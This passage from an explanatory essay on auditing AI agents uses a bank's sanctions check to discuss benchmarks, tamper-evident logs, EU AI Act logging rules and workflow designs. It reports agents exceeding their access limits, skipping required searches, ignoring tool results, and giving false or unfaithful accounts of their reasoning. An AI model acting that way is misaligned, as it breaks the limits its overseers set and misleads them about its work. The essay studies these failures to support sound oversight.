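Another way to expose a skipped step is to make the right answer hard to reach without it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) includes 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property in which a tool returns a different value from the one a model probably remembers. Another 250 tasks come with the same tools but don't need them. A rule-based program and two language models labelled each run by majority vote.

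The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86% of the tasks that required a tool call. Depending on the model, the agent made no valid call in 12% to 29% of these tasks. The bank's rates could be higher or lower. An agent can't recall who owns an obscure company, so it should be more likely to look that up, but it could easily assume without checking that the company isn't under sanctions.

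Some agents called a tool and then ignored the result. For 17 of the models, this happened in 0.7% to 5.5% of the tasks that required a tool, but Llama-3.1-8B did it in 30%. A conformance check that only counted calls would miss this. It would also overrate a model like Llama-3.1-70B, which called a tool in 78% of the tasks that didn't need one. The bank's check would catch an agent that found a match for Ana Moss and approved anyway, because it requires a result with no match.

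A negative answer needs care, because an agent can report "no matches" simply because it searched the wrong place. Flynt asked an agent whether someone had created a certain page in a simulated company's records. The page existed, but the agent said no without opening it. Two language models, shown only the question and the reply, rated the reply 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. This example shows that a judge needs the agent's trace. It isn't evidence that language models are bad judges, since these two had no way of knowing which pages the agent had opened.

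For questions of this kind, GroundEval weights the answer at 0.3 and the search at 0.7, so an agent with the right answer and no credit for its search would still score 0.3. That may be useful for ranking agents, but the bank would want a stricter rule, like the one Cao and colleagues use, where any violation cancels the success.

The opposite problem, doing more than the task allows, is the subject of HarnessAudit. For this benchmark, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 tasks in eight fields, from finance to software, and specified which tools and records each agent could use and what information it could share. Most of the tests used teams of agents. Both scores below run from 0 to 1:

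| Harness and model | Task completion | Respect for limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

Configurations that completed more of the work tended to comply less with the limits. Longer runs had more violations, partly because they offered more opportunities for them. But moving Claude Opus from OpenClaw to Claude Code improved both its completion and compliance scores, so the two goals don't always conflict.

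Access to records was the weakest area in all ten configurations tested. The agents usually chose a reasonable tool but then used it on records they weren't allowed to access. At the bank, an agent might call `get_owners` with another customer's number, so the audit should check for forbidden argument values as well as missing ones. Liu and colleagues also found far fewer violations by single agents than by teams. For record access, single agents scored 0.85 and teams scored 0.63.

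### What a log can prove

All these checks depend on the record. HarnessAudit collects evidence through channels the agents can't see or alter. *Claw-Eval* (2026) does the same with the trace, the logs of the services the agent used, and a snapshot of the environment after the run. If the bank's harness recorded a search for Pendrick Holdings, the sanctions service's log would show whether the request arrived.

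A trace of tool calls doesn't show evidence that reached the agent in another way. If a developer had pasted Ostrel's ownership details into the prompt, the agent could use them without calling `get_owners`, and a check of the calls alone would report a missing step. This is another reason to keep a record of the whole prompt.

To show that nobody has changed a log since, software can link its entries in a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string. Each entry's hash includes the one before it:

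```
h₁ = H(entry₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ + entry₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ + entry₃)
...
```

where + means joining the texts. Suppose a member of staff later inserts the three missing searches into run C. Every hash from that point on changes, and the last one no longer matches the copy that the auditor received on the day. The outside copy is necessary, because someone who controls the whole log could insert the entries and recompute the chain.

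The hash chain shows that the log hasn't changed since the auditor received the hash. It doesn't show that the harness recorded every call, that the sanctions list was up to date, or that the decision was right. If the hash chain for run C is intact, its log is an authentic record of an approval made without a sanctions check.

Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that institutions also need the computation itself to produce the record, rather than someone reconstructing it later from prompts and outputs. Seck's system, Cognitive Core, divides a decision into steps of nine kinds, such as retrieving, classifying and verifying, and adds each step's output to a hash chain as it runs. It can hold a decision until a person has reviewed it.

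The system correctly decided 10 of 11 appeals against refusals to authorise medical treatment, compared with six and five for two ordinary agent designs. The sample is very small, and the appeals test the whole design, so the result is not evidence for the ledger in particular. The ledger does make it easier to see which step produced a finding, but a model wrote the text it stores as reasoning, and that text may leave out what determined the decision.

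### Why the agent's own reasons are weak evidence

Run C might well end with the reason "all checks clear". The model generates those words the same way it generates any others, and they are likely to follow an approval. Nothing in that process guarantees that they match the calls in the trace.

Reasoning that the model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, because it can influence the next call, but it can leave out something that affected the model's choice. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. When adding the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%.

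In the customer check, a note in the file saying that Ostrel's director plays golf with the bank's chairman could work like a hint. The agent might approve Ostrel partly because of the note but write only about the registration and the owners. The experiment doesn't show that written reasoning is usually irrelevant, though, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out, while a long calculation may depend on the written steps.

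Newer models can also reason correctly and then give an answer that doesn't match. Cao and colleagues found that, in the case of the 11 pm flight, Kimi-K2-Thinking converted the time correctly in its reasoning but then told the customer 5 pm. Flynt avoids this problem by ignoring written reasoning and scoring only searches, retrieved documents, citations and answers.

An auditor can still check a stated reason against the trace. The trace is enough to show that "No sanctions matches" is a false account of run C, whatever caused the omission. A reason that agrees with the trace adds little to it. To find out whether the word "nobody" or the golf caused the decision, the auditor would have to rerun the agent with one thing changed at a time, as in debugging.

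### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the organisation using the system.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, which include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A bank's agent that assesses individuals for loans would probably have to meet the 2027 date. The check on companies is probably outside the high-risk categories, though the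 bank may have other reasons to keep the same logs.

The article specifies in detail what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Recording the database would also help the bank, since it would show whether a search had used the outdated sanctions list. Organisations using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP.

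The logging article requires traceability but doesn't require logs to show that the system followed a particular procedure, so a system could comply and still skip steps. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary technical logs don't satisfy even the traceability requirement when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The bank's trace would show that the agent referred a customer to compliance, but not whether anyone there read the file.

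In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, has published observations on agents but has not made new rules for them. Ruppert warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that complicated multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes hard to trace or explain, which complicates auditing. Ruppert also notes that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. A broker therefore can't excuse a missing check by saying the agent's reasoning was hard to follow.

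### When checking the result is enough

For some tasks, it doesn't matter how an agent reached its result, because the result can be checked directly. If an agent claims to have factored a large number, anyone can multiply the factors together to see whether they are correct. The same goes for a proof that a computer can check line by line.

Some of the evidence for auditing the process also supports this objection. The false statements in *Beyond Task Completion* were in the agents' output, so a test that checked every message as well as the database could have caught them without examining the steps the agents took. GroundEval's missing page was a wrong answer. In both cases, part of the problem was that the test checked too little of the result.

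Checking the result is enough when the check covers everything that matters, when it happens before a wrong result can do harm, and when the agent can't break a rule on the way. The tasks an organisation might give an agent differ in how well they meet these conditions:

| Task | Can someone check the whole result? | Does the route matter too? |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | Yes, by multiplication | No, if the agent works only with the number |
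| Copy company details into a form | Yes, field by field | Only if the agent might open records it shouldn't |
| Repair software | Partly, because tests cover only some inputs | Yes, if the agent can change other systems |
| Approve a customer | Only by repeating the searches | Yes, because the bank must make the required checks |

The result of the customer check is especially uninformative because nearly every customer is acceptable. If one in 1,000 is under sanctions, an agent that clears everyone without searching the list will miss every sanctioned customer, but a tester who knows every customer's true status will find it right about 99.9% of them.

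The bank could make the result checkable by having code run the required searches before the agent's approval takes effect. It would then not matter whether the agent had run those searches itself. But the code would have to include the rules for which names to search, so the bank would have moved that part of the work into a fixed procedure.

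## Deciding how much of the process to fix in advance

Having code run the sanctions searches takes one part of the customer check away from the agent and leaves it the rest. The bank could draw that line in many other places. These are the main designs, roughly from the least fixed to the most:

| Design | What the model still works out in each run | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instructions | Order, tools, arguments, the meaning of results, responses to errors, when to stop | Little to write, but a lot to test and audit |
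| Stricter prose with named tools and thresholds | Whatever the text still omits, and whether to follow it | Someone must settle the rules and keep them current |
| Steps released one at a time | How to carry out the current step | Two to three times the running cost, and no view of later steps |
| A plan approved before execution | The plan, then the calls that carry it out | A reviewer's time on every run |
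| A workflow in code that calls the model at set points | The answer to each question the code asks | Programming, and a new branch for each new kind of case |
| Code alone | Nothing | The same programming, and no judgement on cases nobody foresaw |

The first two designs differ only in the text of the prompt. Schabert and Peters found that stricter prose helped because it added detail, since words such as MUST and SHOULD made almost no difference by themselves. But the detail also raised the share of correct answers that were ungrounded from 0.3% to 5.1%. The researchers think the detail gave the model enough information to infer some answers without looking anything up. A bank that uses stricter prose therefore still needs a conformance check.

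Approving a plan first lets a person or a second model object before anything happens. Anthropic used a version of this in a harness for building web applications. Before each stage, one agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and another reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. One of these agreements had 27 criteria. Approval suits long and unusual tasks better than routine ones. A plan for the customer check would be much shorter, with lines as vague as "search for each owner". And if someone at the bank spent two minutes on the plan for each of 50,000 new customers a year, that would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a full-time job. The harness would also have to enforce the plan, since agents often depart from plans that are only in their prompt.

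### Releasing one step at a time

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters kept the procedure on a server. The model called a tool to get the first instruction, carried it out, reported the result and received the next instruction, without ever seeing further ahead. The researchers compared this with putting the same text in the prompt all at once. They used four open-weight models and 13 kinds of procedure from SOP-Bench, for a total of 15,475 runs. A run counted as adherent if it called at least half of the expected tools. The table covers 12 of the procedures and shows each figure with the whole text in the prompt, then with one step at a time:

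| Model | Adherent runs | Correct answers | Correct answers from adherent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% → 95% | 65.5% → 67.8% | 61.0% → 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 81.7% → 79.2% | 78.6% → 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 86.9% → 82.2% | 84.8% → 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 87.8% → 84.0% | 85.5% → 83.8% |

The difference between the last two columns is the rate of ungrounded answers, which fell from 2.1–4.5% of runs to 0.2–0.3%. The three larger models also got 2.5 to 4.7 points fewer answers right overall. The loss of ungrounded answers explains the whole drop for DeepSeek and roughly half of it for GLM and Kimi. The small model gained because it followed the procedure more often, though the rise in its total correct answers could be due to chance.

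The "Know Your Business" procedure, the one closest to the bank's, shows the trade-off most clearly. DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 of 90 to 35, but 36 of the original 73 had come from runs that skipped most of the tools. Kimi's fell from 71 to 54, but the number from runs that followed the procedure rose from 37 to 54. A bank would prefer 54 documented answers to 71 if nearly half of the 71 came from shortcuts, but it couldn't use an agent that gets 40% of its decisions wrong.

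Results varied widely between procedures. Averaged over the four models, correct answers from adherent runs rose by 39.8 percentage points in detecting falsified web traffic and by 13.3 in registering patients. They fell by 21.6 in classifying videos and by 14.0 in one version of detecting referral abuse. Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to branching. A model that sees only the current step can't use a later rule to understand an earlier choice, and it can't correct a mistake in the procedure. On procedures with a single path, the method could make runs almost identical. When classifying dangerous goods, GLM used six sequences of tools when it had the whole text and only one when it got the steps in turn.

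Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, mainly because the harness resent the growing conversation at every step. For Kimi, the cost per run rose from $0.021 to $0.044 and the time from 37 to 81 seconds. For 50,000 customers, the extra cost is $1,150 a year, which is small for a bank.

The step records also helped the researchers repair a procedure. In pilot runs on customer service, the model scored 14 points lower when it received the procedure step by step than when it received the full text. The records showed that the model reached the rule for escalating a case before the rule for recognising that someone had already resolved it. Another agent reordered the rules in under a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points. The pilot used the same tasks as the final test, so the repair may not work as well on new tasks.

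The records from a warehouse procedure revealed a faulty tool. It determined whether a barcode matched by checking whether the order number was even, and its results contradicted the benchmark's answers in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 45% when it followed the steps and used the tool's result. When given the whole text, it scored 57% because it ignored the tool and read the value from the input. Schabert and Peters left this procedure out of the main results.

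Three limits affect how far a bank can rely on the study. The method bundles shorter instructions, hidden later steps and extra advice at each step, such as treating an empty tool result as a success, so nobody can tell which of them helped. The tools were simulations with prepared answers and never timed out. The study measured adherence only by the names of the tools called, so the original Ostrel run, with one search instead of three, would have counted as fully adherent. Under a stricter measure that required every expected tool instead of half, the method lowered adherence for two models instead of raising it, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. The researchers argue that the benchmark doesn't define the necessary tools well enough for the stricter measure, but this measure matters most to a bank that requires every check.

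The server also released the next step when the model reported that it had finished. A bank should make the release depend on the log of tool calls instead.

### Compiling prose into a checked workflow

Before a server can release steps, someone has to cut the procedure into them. Wang, Zheng and Wei (2026), in *COVENANT*, automate this by treating the written procedure as source code and compiling it. Their software splits the document at headings, numbered steps and paragraphs. A language model then labels each piece and extracts the actions and conditions, and ordinary code assembles these into a tree. From the manager's paragraph, the tree might be:

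```
sequence
  step     look up the registration
  step     find out who owns the company
  step     check that nobody involved is on the sanctions list
  branch   is everything in order?
             yes:  approve
             no:   refer to compliance
```

More code turns the tree into a graph of steps and permitted moves. During the run, a controller shows the agent one step at a time, checks each result against requirements taken from the text, and moves on only if it passes. If a result fails, the agent receives an explanation and tries again.

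Wang and colleagues prove that the graph allows exactly the paths in the tree. The proof doesn't cover the tree itself, which depends on a model's interpretation of the prose, so a compliance officer should check it. Every path to approval in the tree above includes the sanctions step, which would rule out a run that made no searches. But the third step still contains the phrase "nobody involved", which an agent could take to mean one person. Whether the controller detected this would depend partly on another model's judgement.

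The researchers tested five models in five agent designs on 120 cases from three benchmarks, each with and without COVENANT. Success rose from 43.2% to 73.1% over 3,000 pairs of runs. COVENANT rescued 1,081 runs that had failed and spoiled 184 that had succeeded. To see which part mattered, they tried four configurations of one agent on 85 of the cases:

| Configuration | Cases solved |
|---|---|
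| Agent alone | 34 |
| Controller offers the permitted actions and the agent chooses | 36 |
| Controller decides the next step from the graph | 60 |
| The same, with checks on each result | 63 |

Nearly all the gain came from no longer letting the agent choose the next step. The checks added little here and slightly reduced success on the full 120 cases. The comparison mixes two versions of the software, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the version difference is unlikely to explain a rise from 36 to 60.

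On airline tasks, COVENANT lowered success by 4 points. In the task it most often caused to fail, the agent had to cancel every reservation with a single passenger, but it frequently cancelled one and stopped. The compiled workflow had no way to express "repeat this for each reservation". The customer check also requires repetition, because the agent must search for each owner.

COVENANT needed 26% more model calls and took 2.5 times as long, averaging 360 seconds per case instead of 145. The 30-point gain also includes help that another user wouldn't get automatically. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers wrote connecting software that tidied arguments and repaired proposed actions, and they used workflows compiled during development. Some checks run after the agent has acted, and rejecting a result doesn't undo an approval already in the bank's records.

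A compiler can check more if the procedure has a stricter form. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026), a proposal from JPMorgan Chase, allows each step at most one outside operation and requires each step to declare the data it reads and writes. The compiler can then reject a workflow that searches for the owners' names before any step has looked them up. It can also report in advance whether the workflow needs a model and which steps call one. This language does have loops, so it could express the search for each owner.

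### Process diagrams and agent scripts

Many organisations already document their procedures as diagrams, often in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes. Conventional software called a process engine can execute these diagrams. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts BPMN diagrams into workflows in which agents carry out selected activities. The diagram determines when an activity happens and what follows it, and the agent decides how to do it. The paper is a vendor's account, since most of its authors work for the company behind the software.

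Fournier and Limonad (2026), in *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, leave an organisation's existing process engine in place and let it consult agents at chosen points. The organisation can switch on three levels of autonomy separately:

| Level | What the agent may do | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry out one activity | Extract the owners' names from a scanned document |
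| Routing | Choose the branch | Decide whether to approve or refer |
| Flow | Recommend a change to the running process | Skip a search because the bank made it yesterday |

Written policies limit what each agent may do, and a separate document lists the kinds of change it may never make. When only the first level is on, an auditor can still read the possible paths from the diagram. The other two levels bring back part of the planning gap, because a model again has to interpret prose to decide what happens next. Fournier and Limonad of IBM demonstrate the system on only one small loan example, so their demonstration doesn't show how often an agent would choose the wrong branch.

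Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, draws the line inside a script. Its Agent Script, generally available since February 2026, has logic instructions, which run as code, and prompt instructions, which go to a model. The script can also hide an action from the model until a condition holds. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, the agent can't see the action that moves the money until code has confirmed both accounts, the amount and the limit. The customer check could use the same idea, here in Python:

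```python
def available_tools(trace, number):
    tools = [get_registration, get_owners, search_sanctions, refer]
    if not missing_checks(trace, number):
        tools.append(approve)
    return tools
```

The function `missing_checks` applies the auditor's rules to the run so far. The agent can make the searches in any order and add others, but it can't approve Ostrel Tools until it has searched for all three names. But the gate doesn't help the agent find a missing search. In the COVENANT experiment, offering an agent only the permitted actions raised its score by just two cases.

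Salesforce's guide also lists ways to get such a script wrong. After every tool call, the platform reruns the block that comes before the model, so an action there that writes a record can write it several times. The platform skips the block that comes after the model if an action's output goes straight to the user. A gate is no more dependable than a prompt if the model itself sets the condition that opens it. These warnings are useful, but they come from a vendor describing its own product, not from tests.

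### Does business logic belong in code?

The bank knows whose names it must search, so having a model work that out 50,000 times a year adds expense and variation for no benefit. The O'Reilly piece supports this argument with a calculation. If each tool call has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that five in a row are all correct is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The 90% figure is out of date, and the calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. But even at 99% per call, 4.9% of five-call runs would contain an error, which is about 2,450 customers a year.

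Salesforce recommends using code for any decision that code can express. In *Building an internal agent*, a developer describes first believing that a model with tools could handle any workflow at the company Imprint, but later coming to think that software solves some problems more simply, cheaply and quickly. Companies that sell models give similar advice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* tells developers to confirm that a task needs an agent, because otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice". Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* recommends a fixed sequence of steps as the default.

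Deployed systems seem to follow this advice, though the evidence is indirect. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an interview study, found that more than 70% of deployed agents used off-the-shelf models without further training. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that explicit workflows dominate in practice. But a team can let an off-the-shelf model choose its own steps in a loop as easily as run it in a workflow, so the 70% doesn't measure how many systems had fixed steps.

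Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, looked at the designs themselves. They analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which people build automations by connecting blocks in a diagram. The most common place for a model was between two blocks of ordinary logic. The researchers also traced what stood between the model's output and an outside action, such as sending an email:

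| Between the model and the action | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| Some logic, such as a condition or a format check | 41.8% |
| Nothing | 26.5% |
| A person's approval | 2.8% |
| The model's output reaches no outside action | 22.7% |
| Could not be traced | 6.2% |

Only 684 templates, about 11%, had error handling that the researchers could link to a model's output. n8n users have already chosen a tool for drawing workflows, so the study can't show whether they would prefer an agent that chooses its own steps. Many public templates are also demonstrations, and a template doesn't show how the system behaves in use. The study does show that fixing the path doesn't ensure the output is checked, since a quarter of these designs pass whatever the model produces directly to the outside world.

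Some judgements also resist being written as rules. In Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine*, the company describes a service agent that recommended competitors' software to customers. Staff added a rule against mentioning any other company's product, and the agent became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. By the company's account, a looser instruction to act in the customer's best interest as a Salesforce employee solved the problem. (Salesforce also claims that developing agents by tuning them in live use is 6 to 10 times faster than traditional coding, but it gives no measurements.)

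### Do better models need less structure?

Anthropic's engineers argue from experience against heavy structure, because every part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do, and a new model can make that assumption false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long tasks too early as it approached its prompt length limit, so their harness periodically restarted it with a fresh prompt and a summary of the work so far. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls these restarts "dead weight" for Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't do this.

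The harness for web applications changed in the same way. With Opus 4.5, it divided the work into stages. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the stages, and the new model built a music-production program in one continuous session of more than two hours. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 filter its own tool results raised its accuracy on a web-search test from 45.3% to 61.6%. The three larger models' losses in *One Step at a Time* suggest that structure can also do harm.

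Yet the engineer kept two parts of the harness. Without the agent that wrote the specification, the builder produced applications with fewer features. The agent that tested the result still found serious gaps, including a record button that did not record. The engineer's evidence is also thin, because it is one person's opinion of a few applications. Removing most of the harness at once had made the results worse and left it unclear which parts mattered, so the engineer then removed one part at a time. The bank could do the same with its test cases whenever it changes models.

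Averaged over the five agent designs, GLM-5.2 scored highest without COVENANT (47%) and gained the most from it (34 points), which doesn't fit the view that stronger models benefit less. MiniMax-M2.7 scored lowest without it (36%) and gained 28 points. In *One Step at a Time*, by contrast, only the smallest model gained. The two methods differ in many ways, and neither study included a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it remains unclear how much the best current models gain or lose from imposed steps.

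Whether the bank should keep a piece of structure depends largely on why it exists. Restarting the prompt makes up for a weakness in the model, so the bank should drop it once the weakness is gone. But the bank has to make the sanctions search however good the model becomes. Anthropic's hosted service for agents reflects a similar division. It lets developers replace the harness as models improve, but keeps a permanent log of events outside the harness.

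### Should a model write the procedure once?

A model can also plan before the first run, by drafting a workflow that people review and then reuse. The O'Reilly piece sums this up as "Generate once, run reliably forever." Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature of the coding tool Claude Code that works partly this way. Claude writes a script to coordinate many agents on a task, such as changing 500 files, and people can read the script and run it again. If the bank did this for the customer check, it would replace 50,000 interpretations of "nobody involved" with a single one, which a compliance officer could correct.

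Zhong and colleagues had 15 models draft workflows for commercial platforms in response to 79 requests, and ran each draft on three test cases. Drafts from the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed checks on their form and logic 80.2% of the time, but gave correct results on only 60.2% of the test cases. Scores tended to fall when the user changed the requirements in later rounds. An automatic repair process, tested on two other models, added up to 6 points. All of these models are about a year old, and no person corrected the drafts, so a reviewed draft from a current model should do better. But the 20-point gap between the two scores shows that a workflow can look right and still give wrong results, so reviewers should run a draft on cases with known answers as well as read it.

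A fixed workflow also may not stay correct forever, as Britain's change of sanctions list shows. Someone has to be responsible for it and retest it when the rules, tools or data change.

### The choice for the customer check

Four features of the bank's task bear on the choice, and the figures below are invented to show how.

The first is volume. Writing the fixed check takes a programmer a few days, which is soon worthwhile at a bank with 50,000 new customers a year. At a firm that vets 50 suppliers a year, an agent that skipped a required search 1% of the time would do so about once every two years, and someone could read all 50 traces in an afternoon. That firm might reasonably choose stricter written instructions instead.

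Branching matters mainly in the search for the owners behind a parent company. If 10% of customers have a company among their owners, an agent could help in 5,000 cases a year.

The cost of an error decides who may clear a possible match, such as "Anna Moss" for "Ana Moss". Suppose that a review by a person costs £10 and that missing a sanctioned customer costs £1 million. Then a person should review the match if

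```
P(model wrongly clears it) × £1,000,000 > £10
P(model wrongly clears it) > 0.001%
```

The bank can't realistically run enough tests to show that the model's error rate is below that. The model can write a note comparing the two people, but a staff member should make the decision.

Finally, the bank must be able to show that it made the required checks for each customer, which is easiest if code makes them.

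Together, these point to a workflow in code with an agent at one set point. It needs only two new lines in the middle of the original program:

```python
names = [company.name] + [o.name for o in owners if o.share > 25]
if any(o.is_company for o in owners):
    names += retry(ask_agent_for_further_owners, owners)    # new
for name in names:
    if retry(search_sanctions, name):
        return record_decision(number, "refer", "possible match: " + name)
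```

The agent gets the two look-up tools but not `record_decision`. It can add names to the list but can't remove any. For Ostrel Tools, the program now searches for all three original names every time, and the agent looks for the people behind Pendrick Holdings. If the agent misses someone, the bank has still made every check that the old program made. If it adds an irrelevant name, the worst result is an unnecessary referral. If it fails three times, the program refers the customer, as it would with any other tool that failed.

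If compliance later decides that searching for a parent company's owners is compulsory, an agent that finds them on most runs will no longer be good enough. A programmer can replace the agent with a short loop for parents on the same register. Trusts and foreign companies would still need the agent, and a member of staff would have to confirm that the list of names is complete.
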